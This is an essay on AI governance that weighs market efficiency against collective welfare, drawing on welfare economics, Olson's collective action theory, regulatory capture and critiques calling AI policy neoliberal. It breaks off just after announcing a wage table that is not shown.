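# Market efficiency and collective welfare in AI governance, and how political support for AI adoption forms

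## Efficiency, collective welfare and the groups that back AI adoption

AI governance covers the laws, principles and plans through which governments and international bodies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Each of these is called a governance framework, and they differ considerably in how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and regulators can fine companies that breach it. The AI Principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, are commitments that governments have endorsed but no court enforces. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists what federal agencies should do, and a later president can drop it.

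Debates about these frameworks often mix two questions. The first is whether the frameworks rank market efficiency above collective welfare. Market efficiency means getting the largest total gain from resources, measured by what people would pay, regardless of who receives it. Collective welfare is the well-being of all members of a society, including how it is distributed and what they hold or decide in common. Critics who call AI policy neoliberal think the frameworks clearly put efficiency first. The second question is whether AI adoption, the spread of AI into use by firms, workers, consumers and public bodies, creates the political support that sustains it. The argument that it does is that the early gains go to people who already have jobs and to firms that adopt AI, and that these people and firms then become a constituency, a group whose shared interest leads it to vote, lobby or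 speak for a policy.

The disputes all involve how well interest groups are organized. If the people who gain from AI are few and well funded, while those who lose are many and scattered, legislators will hear mostly from the gainers. The rules may then favor efficiency even if nobody involved holds it as an ideal. In the *Introduction* to a conference volume on AI and political economy, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues describe how politics affects the path of technology and how the expected path of technology, through interest groups, affects politics. Market-friendly wording in a law therefore does not by itself show that its drafters believed in markets, since lobbying could have produced the same text.

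### Two ways of adding up gains and losses

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone objects to such changes, but they are rare. Most public policies hurt somebody, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that the Pareto principle can't be used to evaluate those policies.

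In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser standard. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Kaldor had in mind Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. If the bread buyers gained more than the landowners lost, repeal passed the test. Kaldor called whether the landowners should be compensated "a political question", as quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

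A social welfare function works differently. It takes the well-being of every person and combines the figures into one number for the whole society, so that policies can compete on that number. The economist Maximilian Kasy, in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ is the well-being of person i. For a small change in policy, the change in social welfare is the sum of each person's gain or loss multiplied by a weight, ωᵢ, for that person:

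dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ

If gains and losses are measured in money and all weighted equally, this amounts to adding up the money, as some models in law and economics do. Equal weighting is still a choice someone has made, and Kasy points out that under it an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as an extra euro for a starving person.

A hypothetical rule affects a hundred people. It gives 1,200 a year to each of the ten who earn 120,000 and imposes a cost of 100 a year on each of the ninety who earn 20,000.

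| | Ten people on 120,000 | Ninety people on 20,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per person | +1,200 | −100 | |
| Sum of the money | +12,000 | −9,000 | +3,000 |
| Sum of the changes in log income | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.35 |

The rule passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because total gains exceed total losses by 3,000. It fails if welfare is the sum of the logarithms of income. This measure counts equal percentage changes equally at every income, so a dollar matters six times as much to someone on 20,000 as to someone on 120,000. The ninety losses of half a percent then outweigh the ten gains of 1 percent.

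The rule fails under the logarithm and under any other weights that value a poorer person's dollar at more than 1.33 times a richer person's (12,000 divided by 9,000). The two measures agree if the ten actually compensate the ninety, a transfer that Kaldor left to politics. If each of the ten pays 900, the ninety are back where they started, the ten keep 300 each, and the rule passes on both measures.

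The US government has changed its position on this choice. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, to include a formula for income weights. The formula would give a dollar for the poorer group in the table about twelve times the weight of a dollar for the richer group, twice the ratio that logarithms give. The office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) records. Traditional analysis of the 2003 kind counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues for weights on the grounds that economic analysis overemphasizes efficiency in allocation at the expense of actual welfare.

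Both measures have known defects. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the Kaldor-Hicks test can contradict itself. When a change increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another, the move from situation A to situation B may pass the test, and so may the move back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the test favors the rich, who are willing to pay more because they have more money. A social welfare function with unequal weights avoids that bias but requires comparing well-being between people. Kaldor and Hicks were trying to avoid such comparisons, and economists have no agreed way to make them. Economic growth is not a sufficient measure either, because a rise in national income tracks a rise in social welfare only under strict assumptions, above all that the distribution of income is already the best one.

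The two sums also leave out who made the rule, so the totals in the table would be the same whether the hundred people voted for it or a company imposed it on them. Kasy treats self-determination as a goal in itself, which better totals cannot replace, and extends it to data and computing infrastructure, which he calls the means of prediction. His example is a health insurer that buys patients' disease records to learn which publicly known traits predict the disease. Every patient who sells gains a little, but once the insurer learns the pattern, premiums rise for everyone at high risk, whether or not they sold their records. Giving each person ownership of their own data does not prevent this, because the insurer can still learn the pattern if any one person refuses, so only a collective decision can stop it.

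### Why AI systems produce winners and losers

Kasy's broader argument starts from the observation that engineers build AI systems to maximize a measurable objective, such as clicks, sales or correct predictions. The people a system affects have different objectives, which often conflict. The system will therefore almost always leave some people better off and others worse off by their own objectives, and any overall judgment of it has to weigh some people's gains against others' losses.

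A social network that ranks posts to maximize advertising clicks may be doing exactly what its owner wants, even if teenagers' mental health suffers. The conflict is then between the company and everyone else, not between the company and its software. In Kasy's other example, public employment agencies have considered software that maximizes the share of proposed matches that end in a job, which is much easier to measure than the quality of a match. Combined with penalties for people who turn a job down, this could systematically push workers into jobs below their qualifications and lower their wages.

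This argument is conceptual, and much of it would apply to any profit-seeking firm using any tool. The point about measurement is more specific to AI. An optimizing system does not account for whatever its designers did not measure, and this problem gets worse as the system gets better at optimizing. The premise also fits an advertising system better than a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for thousands of different purposes. Who gains and who loses from a chatbot probably depends more on who deploys it and for what.

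Kasy does not claim to know who the losers will be. In the standard economic model, better technology raises total output but can raise or lower any given group of workers' wages. Institutions affect which way those wages move. Where strong unions stop firms from cutting wages or dismissing staff, automation saves firms less money, and they have more reason to invest in tools and training that make their existing workers more productive.

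Kasy notes that one can infer, from the policies a society adopts, the welfare weights that would justify them. He regards these inferred weights as a measure of effective social power. A government that adopted the rule in the table would be acting as if a poorer person's dollar were worth at most a third more than a richer person's. Its officials might believe that, or they might have adopted the rule because the ten attended the hearing and the ninety did not.

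### Why gainers may organize when losers do not

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why the ninety would stay at home. He argued that members of a large group generally will not act together on a shared interest, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists had commonly assumed that they would. If farmers win a tariff that raises the price of their crop, every grower of that crop benefits, including those who never paid dues to the farm lobby. One farmer's dues will not determine whether the tariff passes, so each has reason to let the others pay, and the lobby may never form.

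Small groups have less of this problem. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs 1,000 and would determine whether the rule in the table takes effect. Any one of the ten gainers could pay for the whole campaign and still be 200 ahead in the first year. The ninety losers together stand to lose 9,000 a year, but none would sensibly give more than 100 to stop the rule. Matching the campaign would take at least ten of them, each giving the full amount they stand to lose.

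Large groups do sometimes organize, through what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm bureaus gave members priority access to government agricultural advisers. Selective incentives are easier to obtain for people who are already established. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson observes that the unemployed share an interest but are nowhere organized around it, because they have no workplace to gather in and no job that could carry a membership rule. He concludes that the overall effect of collective action tends to be "anti-egalitarian and pro-establishment". If AI displaces workers, they will be badly placed to lobby about it. Workers who still have their jobs but fear displacement are better placed, and their unions may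 well organize against adoption.

Agrawal and colleagues report a similar case from AI policy. Economists have built models in which more varied social media feeds and less targeted political advertisements would reduce polarization, but it is unclear who would campaign for either.

Olson's theory only partly supports the claim that those who gain from AI will defend its adoption. The few companies that build the most capable models are a small group with large stakes, so one would expect them to lobby. Millions of employees save an hour or two a week with a chatbot, but by the same reasoning they should not organize. They may still vote, since voting takes so little effort that people often disregard the effort, as Olson recognized. In a 1971 appendix, he also took up a suggestion by Richard Wagner, who had reviewed his book, that politicians seeking votes may serve a large group even if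 it has no organization. Such politicians could serve those who lose from AI as well as those who gain.

Olson also argued that business power has limits. Single industries do well on matters that mainly concern themselves, such as tariffs and tax loopholes, partly because they are small groups. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Business as a whole is harder to organize because it is a large group, and it faces organized opponents on issues that divide the nation. Olson noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws. Industry is therefore more likely to influence an obscure technical standard for AI than a public fight over jobs.

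George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), applied similar reasoning to regulators. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Industries give political parties votes and resources in return, while each voter loses too little to have a reason to find out about it. This became the theory of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it governs instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

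Regulatory capture can be inefficient. Stigler expected an industry to gain less from political favors than everyone else lost. His main example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share cash with any new refiner. A rule like that fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. So if industry has captured AI governance, the result could harm both efficiency and collective welfare, and it would be a mistake to criticize that governance for putting markets first.

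Stigler's own evidence was mixed. Across 48 American states in the early 1930s, limits on truck weights were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads had less to fear from truck competition and where roads were better. Those three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler acknowledged that his results on which occupations obtained licensing laws were weaker, with more than half of the coefficients statistically insignificant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article.

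Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a less absolute version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which regulation may improve health or safety and still protect large firms, because they can afford its fixed costs more easily than small ones. Proving a new drug safe is expensive for every company and drives some out of business, and many smaller banks left the market after the US financial reforms of 2010. On this view, a large AI developer might gain from strict safety rules as well as from lax ones, so its support for a bill is weak evidence about whom the bill would serve.

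## The case that AI governance puts markets first

Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) make the most developed version of the charge in their conference paper *AI Policy for Whom?*. They argue that AI policy is dominated by neoliberal ideology, roughly meaning a preference for free markets, deregulation and a minimal state. Their main examples are the EU AI Act and the OECD principles, which they think rank growth and innovation above justice, equity and collective welfare. They partly blame corporate lobbying, but most of the paper is about the view of the individual that they think underlies Western law, a problem that would remain without lobbying.

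### From the rational individual to the affordable fine

Liberal thinkers since John Locke have held that people have rights by nature, and the United Nations restated the idea in its declaration of human rights after the Second World War. Ericson and colleagues do not dispute the ideal, but they object that using a right takes money, access to a court and enough knowledge to recognize a violation, all of which people have in very unequal amounts. A law that does not account for this inequality treats everyone as self-sufficient. It also treats everyone as rational, in that they know their own interests, can rank them and can find the most efficient way to serve them.

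The authors think this model took hold because markets need it. Trade requires consent that is clear and legally binding, so jurists imagined a person capable of giving it, and lawmakers wrote rules for that person. Research on how people decide does not support the model. Experience, emotion and culture shape what people perceive, and people tend to settle for a good outcome instead of searching for the best one.

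For AI, the main consequence is that protection depends on consent and individual rights. The authors read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as letting a company collect and use a person's data once it has informed them and they have agreed. The authors consider meaningful consent nearly impossible because AI systems are so complex and the routes that data take are so hard to see. Better information would not help in cases like Kasy's health insurer, which can profile even people who refuse consent.

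The law makes exceptions for some people who plainly do not fit the model. The paper calls these "posed vulnerabilities" because a person gets extra protection only after the law has labeled them vulnerable under criteria fixed in advance. Its example is the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. Everyone outside the labeled groups counts as competent and bears the consequences of their own choices, so harm to a group becomes a special case. The paper also claims that the Act has no framework for assessing communal or systemic risks. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

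Companies largely regulate themselves. They assess their own risks, document their systems and publish information about them, and they pay a fine if they break the rules. Ericson and colleagues say that large firms can treat these fines as a minor operating cost. Because the law treats a corporation as a single abstract entity, executives who make harmful decisions are seldom held personally responsible. Once the paperwork is complete and individuals have consented, a company can leave others to bear the social and environmental harm.

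The paper uses a hypothetical country to show who those others might be. Its government responds to a shortage of health workers by handing more and more tasks to AI systems. Patients then face the systems' errors, but those with money can pay a private doctor for a second opinion. The risk therefore falls mostly on everyone else, even though no rule favors the rich. The paper adds that a government can get the same result by doing nothing about the shortage and waiting for companies to sell a remedy.

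The argument is most convincing on consent and fits the AI Act less well. The authors themselves say the Act requires companies to reduce and document risks, and a company cannot escape those duties by getting a user to click "agree". They also cite the Act's exceptions for police, migration and national security authorities as a failure of the neoliberal model. These exceptions let the authorities use AI in ways that are otherwise prohibited, or with less transparency, and may well harm migrants and other marginalized people. But they also expand the power of the state, which is not what one would expect from a preference for minimal government.

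The claim about fines needs numbers that the paper does not give. Suppose a company can earn 100 million by breaking a rule, and regulators catch one violation in five. If the company cares only about money, it will comply only when the fine exceeds 500 million. If fines are too low, legislators could raise them or hire more inspectors, and either would keep the market logic that the authors reject. Their better argument is that a fine leaves the harmful system running. An order to suspend the system also costs the company money, so it too works as an incentive, but it stops the harm while the case goes on.

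### Workers, market power and the global South

Ericson and colleagues hold that policymakers overvalue efficiency. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), at the American research institute Data & Society, doubt that employers measure it properly. In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, they argue that efficiency has no stable meaning, and that whoever picks the measure decides who has to work harder. They drew on existing research and on 15 interviews with 21 experts in fields from warehousing to health care. Meta executives have told employees to use AI to work "five times faster", a figure the researchers consider arbitrary. Amazon simulates its warehouses with artificial data, then uses the simulations to set benchmarks for the people who work there.

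Some gains also cancel out. Health insurers use AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals use it to write the appeals. Each side becomes more productive by its own measure, but patients may get no more care than before. This contest is close to pure waste in terms of market efficiency. An economist who cared only about efficiency could therefore share the complaint that AI adoption is often inefficient.

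Mateescu and colleagues describe a similar cycle in government. Congress added work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans on low incomes, which left state agencies with millions of verifications to process. Some agencies are now trying to use AI to cope. Cuts and new paperwork leave an agency without enough capacity, a technology company offers to fill the gap, and the agency comes to depend on the company. They call this institutional capture. Unlike in regulatory capture, the company gains its hold by supplying a service and doesn't need to influence any rules.

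The interviews took place in mid-2025 with labor and civil society leaders, policy experts and researchers. They are a good source on what worries people close to organized workers, but they don't reliably show how common each practice is. The primer's statement that AI's efficiency gains "remain to be proven" predates the much more capable systems of 2026. Its point about control is less dated. Citing the Brookings Institution, the primer notes a mismatch between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and the sectors where workers have unions. Many of the people with the most at stake therefore lack the kind of organization that Olson thought large groups need.

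The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization, focuses on market power. In its report *Artificial Power* (2025), it asks whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, and sets aside whether ChatGPT is useful. A few large companies own the cloud computing, data and channels to customers that start-ups need to grow. The institute sees a sign of this in the US government's antitrust case against Google, during which OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser. Cloud companies can also profit from selling computing power to AI developers even if the developers never make money.

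The institute adds that AI often fails at basic tasks, which was true of systems in 2025 and earlier. But it says its objection would hold even if the technology worked well. On this argument, a stronger technology in the same few hands would make the concentration worse. The institute also claims that AI's benefits go to companies and not to workers or the public. This is an empirical claim, and market structure does not guarantee that it is true, since companies with great market power have sometimes given consumers free or cheap products.

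Anita Gurumurthy and Deepti Bharthur's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), which the Indian organization IT for Change submitted to the United Nations technology envoy, extends the complaint to relations between countries. Nearly all the dominant companies and infrastructure are American or Chinese. Poorer countries therefore depend on foreign investment, computing and intellectual property, and trade rules on data limit how their governments can respond. The paper also criticizes the "responsible AI" framework that the OECD and many companies promote. It argues that the framework reduces questions of justice to questions of product safety, such as whether a system malfunctions, and ignores whether a community wanted the system at all.

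They share Peltzman's worry about small companies, which may have to follow rules written for the most capable models. A country in the global South that copied a strict foreign law could become more dependent on the companies the law was meant to restrain. This possibility complicates the argument of critics who judge a government's commitment to the public by how strictly it regulates.

### Whether criticism helps the industry

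In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to the critics themselves. They describe AI as a project in which financiers and technology companies build networks of wealth and power. Much of the debate about AI, they say, consists of decoys. A decoy is a topic that draws attention away from those networks and helps them grow, even though discussing it seems to hold the industry to account.

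Arguing over what AI really is can be a decoy because the term's vagueness helps companies attract money. Treating AI as inevitable is another decoy, since it justifies investing now and leaves the public only the details to discuss. While commentators debate how many jobs AI will replace, companies use AI as a cover for ordinary restructuring and for moving work abroad. Talk of safety, especially of threats to human survival, suggests that the companies building the most powerful systems are the right ones to manage the danger. Regulation can also be a decoy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license AI developers, and the authors observe that established companies have long gained from rules they helped to write.

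Leach (2026), in *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, studied the series of hearings that included Altman's appearance. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that alternatives to the approaches they favored came across as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This supports the idea that industry set the terms of the discussion. The later section on lobbying covers whether it also set the terms of any law.

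According to the decoy theory, a company is protecting its power whether it fights regulation or asks for it. The theory would explain nothing if every possible rule counted as a decoy. Vertesi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving an example of a better law, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which designates certain large companies as "gatekeepers" and regulates how they deal with others. The AI Act, by contrast, mostly regulates products and in many cases lets companies assess the risks of their own systems. The test is thus whether a rule covers relationships among companies and their investors, or only the behavior of software.

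By that test, some of what other critics want is itself a decoy. Ericson and colleagues recommend impact assessments with input from affected communities, and IT for Change wants regular audits and published documentation. Vertesi and colleagues reply, in effect, that looking inside an algorithm does not reveal who holds power over it, and that consulting communities can recruit them into a project they have no chance to refuse. Their argument depends largely on whether attention to products reduces attention to market structure. They do not measure this, and the EU's record counts against it, since the same institutions passed both the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act within about two years. Vertesi and colleagues do say they do not wish to denigrate work on bias or safety.

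### What the critics want

Ericson and colleagues would add non-financial penalties. Regulators could suspend a system, force a company to redesign it, order an audit, or bar the company from public contracts. Ericson and colleagues would also have communities govern pooled data, citing Barcelona's DECODE project and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that preserves and safeguards recordings of its language. This proposal addresses the consent problem most directly, though a community would still have to decide who speaks for it and what happens to members who disagree.

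They also want governments to fund independent AI laboratories, modeled on public broadcasters, and computing clusters that civil society and cooperatives can use. Without these, private companies would keep control of the core technology even under good regulation. IT for Change has a similar international plan. It wants a research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and development aid to fund AI research in poorer countries. It would also require private developers who build on public data to give something back.

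The critics mostly look to unions to protect workers. The AI Now Institute calls worker organizing the clearest path to protection, and Mateescu and colleagues cite a case in which it worked. An arbitrator ruled that managers at the news outlet Politico had broken the AI terms of their newsroom's union contract because the company's AI tools fell short of its journalistic standards. Ericson and colleagues would let people affected by an AI system contest and halt it. They would also limit lobbying, require disclosure of conflicts of interest, and restrict the "revolving door" between government and industry.

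None of this requires abandoning capitalism. Private companies can pay suspension costs, bargain with unions, compete with a public laboratory and disclose their lobbying while still belonging to their shareholders. The AI Now Institute's plan to break up dominant companies would increase the number of private companies. Vertesi and colleagues ask for higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and fewer tax loopholes, which are all adjustments to a market economy. Ericson and colleagues call their approach anti-capitalist, but they write that "one does not have to be a communist or socialist" to support it. They name Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes among those who wanted the state to restrain capital, and describe their measures as common in public policy.

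*Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, describes a system that would be more like an actual break, drawing on the work of the scholar Aaron Benanav. Firms would compete on measures that citizens had chosen democratically, with no role for returns to private shareholders. They could not hoard earnings or choose the long-term direction of the economy. Ericson and colleagues come closest to this when they call for democratic control over technological infrastructure. Their paper leaves open whether this means some public computing alongside private data centers, which is compatible with capitalism, or voters deciding what all large data centers are for, which would take away most of the control that private ownership gives.

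Readers could therefore accept nearly the whole program and reject the ideology attached to it. Shearer and Davies, writing about the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in the social-democratic journal Renewal, make a related criticism with much less theory. The plan gives the state an active role in shaping AI, but they call it "blind or resigned" to the market power of a handful of firms. Their criticism does not use the word "neoliberal," which people don't usually associate with an active state.

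Some on the left also think the critique will not persuade many voters. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, argues that the left falls back on abstractions such as corporate power and governance when it should describe what people's lives would be like under its policies. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* had already tried to meet that kind of objection by proposing to organize around things people can see, including cuts to government services, data centers in their neighborhoods, and software that sets individual prices and wages. Local activists in the Netherlands and Chile had by then won pauses in data center construction without needing a theory of the legal subject.

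### One word for Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Scholars have long had trouble with the word "neoliberal." Boas and Gans-Morse (2009), in *Neoliberalism*, examined 148 articles on neoliberalism published in politics and development journals between 1990 and 2004. They found that 69 percent of the articles did not define the term, even when a passing explanation counted as a definition. Only 3 percent used the word favorably, and Boas and Gans-Morse found no contemporary writer who applied it to themselves. Some articles used it for policies such as privatization, and others for a whole model of development, an ideology or a school of economics. Its meaning had also nearly reversed since German economists of the Freiburg School first used it for a moderate liberalism that rejected laissez-faire. A supporter of the AI Act might have welcomed the label in that original sense.

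In *The Uses and Abuses of "Neoliberalism"*, an essay in Dissent, the historian Daniel Rodgers divides the meanings of "neoliberalism" a little differently, into a form of capitalism, a body of ideas, a set of policies and a culture. Each already has its own name, such as "finance capitalism" or "market fundamentalism", and Rodgers argues that these older names make it clearer what would have to change. *Neoliberalism as concept* (Venugopal, 2015) likewise finds the term incoherent, with contradictory meanings. *Against neoliberalism as a concept* rejects the term from within the left, arguing that only academics use it and that countries' experiences have differed too much for it to cover them all.

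Unlike most of the articles in that sample, Ericson and colleagues say what they mean by neoliberalism, but they use the word for several things at once: a theory of the person, a taste for measurable results, a way of running public services and a pattern of favoring big companies. A government could have any of these without the others. They also describe neoliberalism as a doctrine of freeing markets from outside regulation and, in the same section, as one with its own style of regulation. The second description has some historical basis, since markets depend on laws about property and contracts. But if both descriptions apply, a new AI law and the absence of one could both count as neoliberal.

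China illustrates the difficulty. The authors say that Chinese AI regulation contains the same concepts as European and American law, but they explain those concepts through Locke, the Enlightenment and the GDPR's rules on consent, and they analyze no Chinese law. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, the economist Isabella Weber argues that China moved gradually toward markets without "wholesale assimilation to global neoliberalism". *State Capitalism, Imperialism and China* (Weber 2023) reports that "state capitalism" is increasingly replacing "neoliberalism" as the term for present-day economies.

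Wijaya and Jayasuriya support the critics' view. They see a "militarised neoliberalism" in both the United States and China, with new institutions that combine economic and security aims, though they grant that China's path has been very different from America's. If so, "militarised" is the more informative word of the two. A European law that fines companies, an American plan that removes obstacles for them and a Chinese system in which the state directs them may all serve growth. Calling them all neoliberal conveys little more than that, and someone choosing between policies would need to know how they differ.

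Ericson and colleagues could answer that their argument does not depend on the word "neoliberal", and that seems right. The problem with consent, the treatment of group harm as an exception and the weakness of self-assessment are claims about specific laws, and they would be unaffected if the word were deleted. But the paper would lose its claim that a single ideology explains them.

### From the wording of a law to its priorities

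Even correctly identifying a law's assumptions may reveal little about its priorities. Legislators may write in terms of individual rights because courts know how to enforce them, and a right that one person wins in court can change how a company treats everyone. Conversely, a declaration can invoke humanity and the common good throughout without creating any obligations.

*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) makes a testable version of the critics' claim. Its survey of more than thirty frameworks from governments, international bodies, companies and civil society found none with an enforceable numerical limit tied to the welfare of society as a whole. Such a limit might require action if unemployment passed a set level. The frameworks that mentioned labor either classed hiring and similar decisions as high-risk uses or expressed a hope that AI would benefit humanity.

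The survey is useful evidence of a gap, but it does not show that the frameworks place efficiency above welfare. That would also require evidence that they set enforceable targets for efficiency, which the survey did not look for. The paper's own explanation is that drafters concentrated on the risks of individual models and gave little thought to the stability of the economy, which could happen under any ideology.

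*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes another check, which is to compare the groups a policy document names with its drafters and witnesses. Leach's Senate hearings would do badly on this measure. A gap in attendance doesn't determine the outcome, because legislators sometimes vote against the people who testified, but a pattern of such gaps across many laws would be hard to dismiss.

The most direct evidence would come from decisions in which the two goals conflict. Kasy's idea of inferring welfare weights from policies suggests how to interpret these decisions. Suppose a legislature considers two rules. The first would cost AI companies 100 million a year and save low-paid workers 60 million, while the second would cost the companies 60 million and save the workers 100 million.

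| What the legislature puts first | Costs companies 100, saves workers 60 | Costs companies 60, saves workers 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | Rejects | Adopts |
| Collective welfare, with a worker's dollar weighted at 2 | Adopts | Adopts |
| The industry's interests | Rejects | Rejects |

If a legislature adopted rules like the first, that would be evidence against the critics' claim. Rejecting rules like the second would fail both workers and the market efficiency test, so capture would explain that decision better than a preference for markets would. Ericson and colleagues tend not to distinguish capture from putting markets first. They could reply that the two go together in practice, since they hold that neoliberal regulation ends up favoring companies that are already dominant. Readers can use the table to check this, at least where someone has estimated the costs and benefits.

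The authors could also reply that their claim is about what dominates AI policy, so a few protective rules would not refute it. They note that governments rarely ban uses of AI and usually add exceptions when they do. That is a fair answer to an objection based on a single ban. But to show what dominates, they would need to count many rules and consider how regulators enforced them, and the paper discusses only a few provisions of European law in any detail.

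## The case that efficiency-minded rules serve collective welfare

Most defenders of efficient rules share their critics' goal but disagree about how to reach it. In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), Yale law professor Zachary Liscow observes that law and economics scholars commonly take well-being as the ultimate aim of policy. They favor efficient rules because these leave more to redistribute through taxes and transfers, or because they expect gains and losses to even out across many policies. On this view, an AI law that puts growth first may still be better for the people its critics want to protect.

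### What a delay costs

Pensions, public services and transfers to the poor come out of national income, so growth makes them easier to pay for. Growth also compounds, so a delay costs more than it first appears.

Suppose income per person starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. AI adoption would raise growth to 3 percent for ten years, after which it would return to 2 percent. A new rule delays adoption by three years.

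| Year | Without AI | AI gain starts at once | AI gain starts three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106.1 | 109.3 | 106.1 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.4 | 130.5 |
| 13 | 129.4 | 142.6 | 142.6 |

Over the thirteen years, the delay costs each person about 35, a little more than a third of a year's starting income. A government that collects 30 percent of income in tax would have about 10 less per person to spend. After those thirteen years, the loss stops because the late starter has caught up. A rule that permanently lowered growth would do far more damage. Growth of 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent leaves income 14 percent lower after thirty years. Anyone arguing about the cost of an AI rule therefore needs to say whether the rule would delay a gain or reduce it.

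Delaying AI adoption can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If they are right, each year of resistance results in deaths that the cars would have prevented.

The same arithmetic can justify a delay. Suppose three years of testing removed a one-in-ten chance of a harm equivalent to losing more than three and a half years' income. A regulator who cared only about efficiency would require the testing, because the expected harm avoided would exceed the loss from waiting.

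### Efficient rules and redistributive taxes

Growth does not determine who receives the extra income. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue that taxes and transfers should handle distribution, while other laws should aim mainly at efficiency. They accept that taxes discourage work, but a law that takes more from people as they earn more discourages it just as much, because people deciding whether to earn another dollar consider everything they would lose from it. Unlike an income tax, such a law also distorts the activity it regulates.

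Their main example concerns accidents. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause, and accidents cost each person 1,000 a year, including precautions. A redistributive alternative sets damages higher for rich injurers and lower for poor ones. Accidents then cost 500 a year for someone with no income and 2,000 for someone earning 100,000. The rich take more care than is efficient, and the poor take less. The government can replace this rule with strict liability and adjust the income tax to match (a minus sign means the person receives money):

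| | No income | Income of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tax | −2,000 | 18,000 |
| Accident costs, redistributive rule | 500 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **−1,500** | **20,000** |
| Adjusted tax | −2,500 | 19,000 |
| Accident costs, strict liability | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **−1,500** | **20,000** |

Everyone ends up with the same amount under both arrangements and has the same reason to work. But if incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, accidents cost 1,250 per person under the redistributive rule and 1,000 under strict liability. The government collects the difference of 250 per person and can use it to make everybody better off.

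Applied to AI, the argument implies that a government should allow software that does clerical work more cheaply, then tax the gains and support the clerks. The government would still regulate AI companies. Under strict liability, for example, a company would pay for all the harm its systems cause, which is tougher than the self-assessment and affordable fines that Ericson and colleagues criticize.

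The proof is narrower than the conclusion, however. It shows that legal rules should not depend on income, because an income tax can adjust for income better. But people with equal incomes owe the same income tax, even though the law may affect them differently and they may respond to it differently. A translator whose pay has fallen to 40,000 owes the same tax as a nurse who has always earned 40,000. A rule aimed at the translator's situation could address a loss that the tax does not account for, even if the rule is somewhat inefficient.

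### Workers whom AI replaces and workers who build it

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out which taxes would let all three groups of workers in their model gain. Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as translation, customer service and routine coding. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and could also work productively elsewhere. The third group, which includes nurses and teachers, uses AI without building it or competing with it.

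While AI is spreading, firms can give the same task to AI or to a substitutable worker, so the worker's wage must match the price of AI. As AI production becomes more efficient, that price falls and the wage falls with it, even if the AI industry employs few people. Complementary workers gain because AI developers and other employers compete for them, and their wages rise faster than total output. The third group's wages rise in line with output.

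The gap between the first two groups follows a simple formula:

w_C / w_S = (A · Φ)^(1/α)

Here w_C is the complementary wage, w_S is the substitutable wage, A is the productivity of AI production, α is complementary workers' share of the cost of building AI, and Φ is a constant that depends only on α. The formula does not include the number of workers in each group, so retraining translators as engineers would move them to the higher wage but would not narrow the gap for those who are not retrained.

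If only complementary workers build AI, α and Φ both equal 1, and the ratio of the wages is A. The next table shows an example of this case with one worker of each type. The example leaves out the third group, treats the two types as equally important in the rest of the economy, and starts wages at 100.

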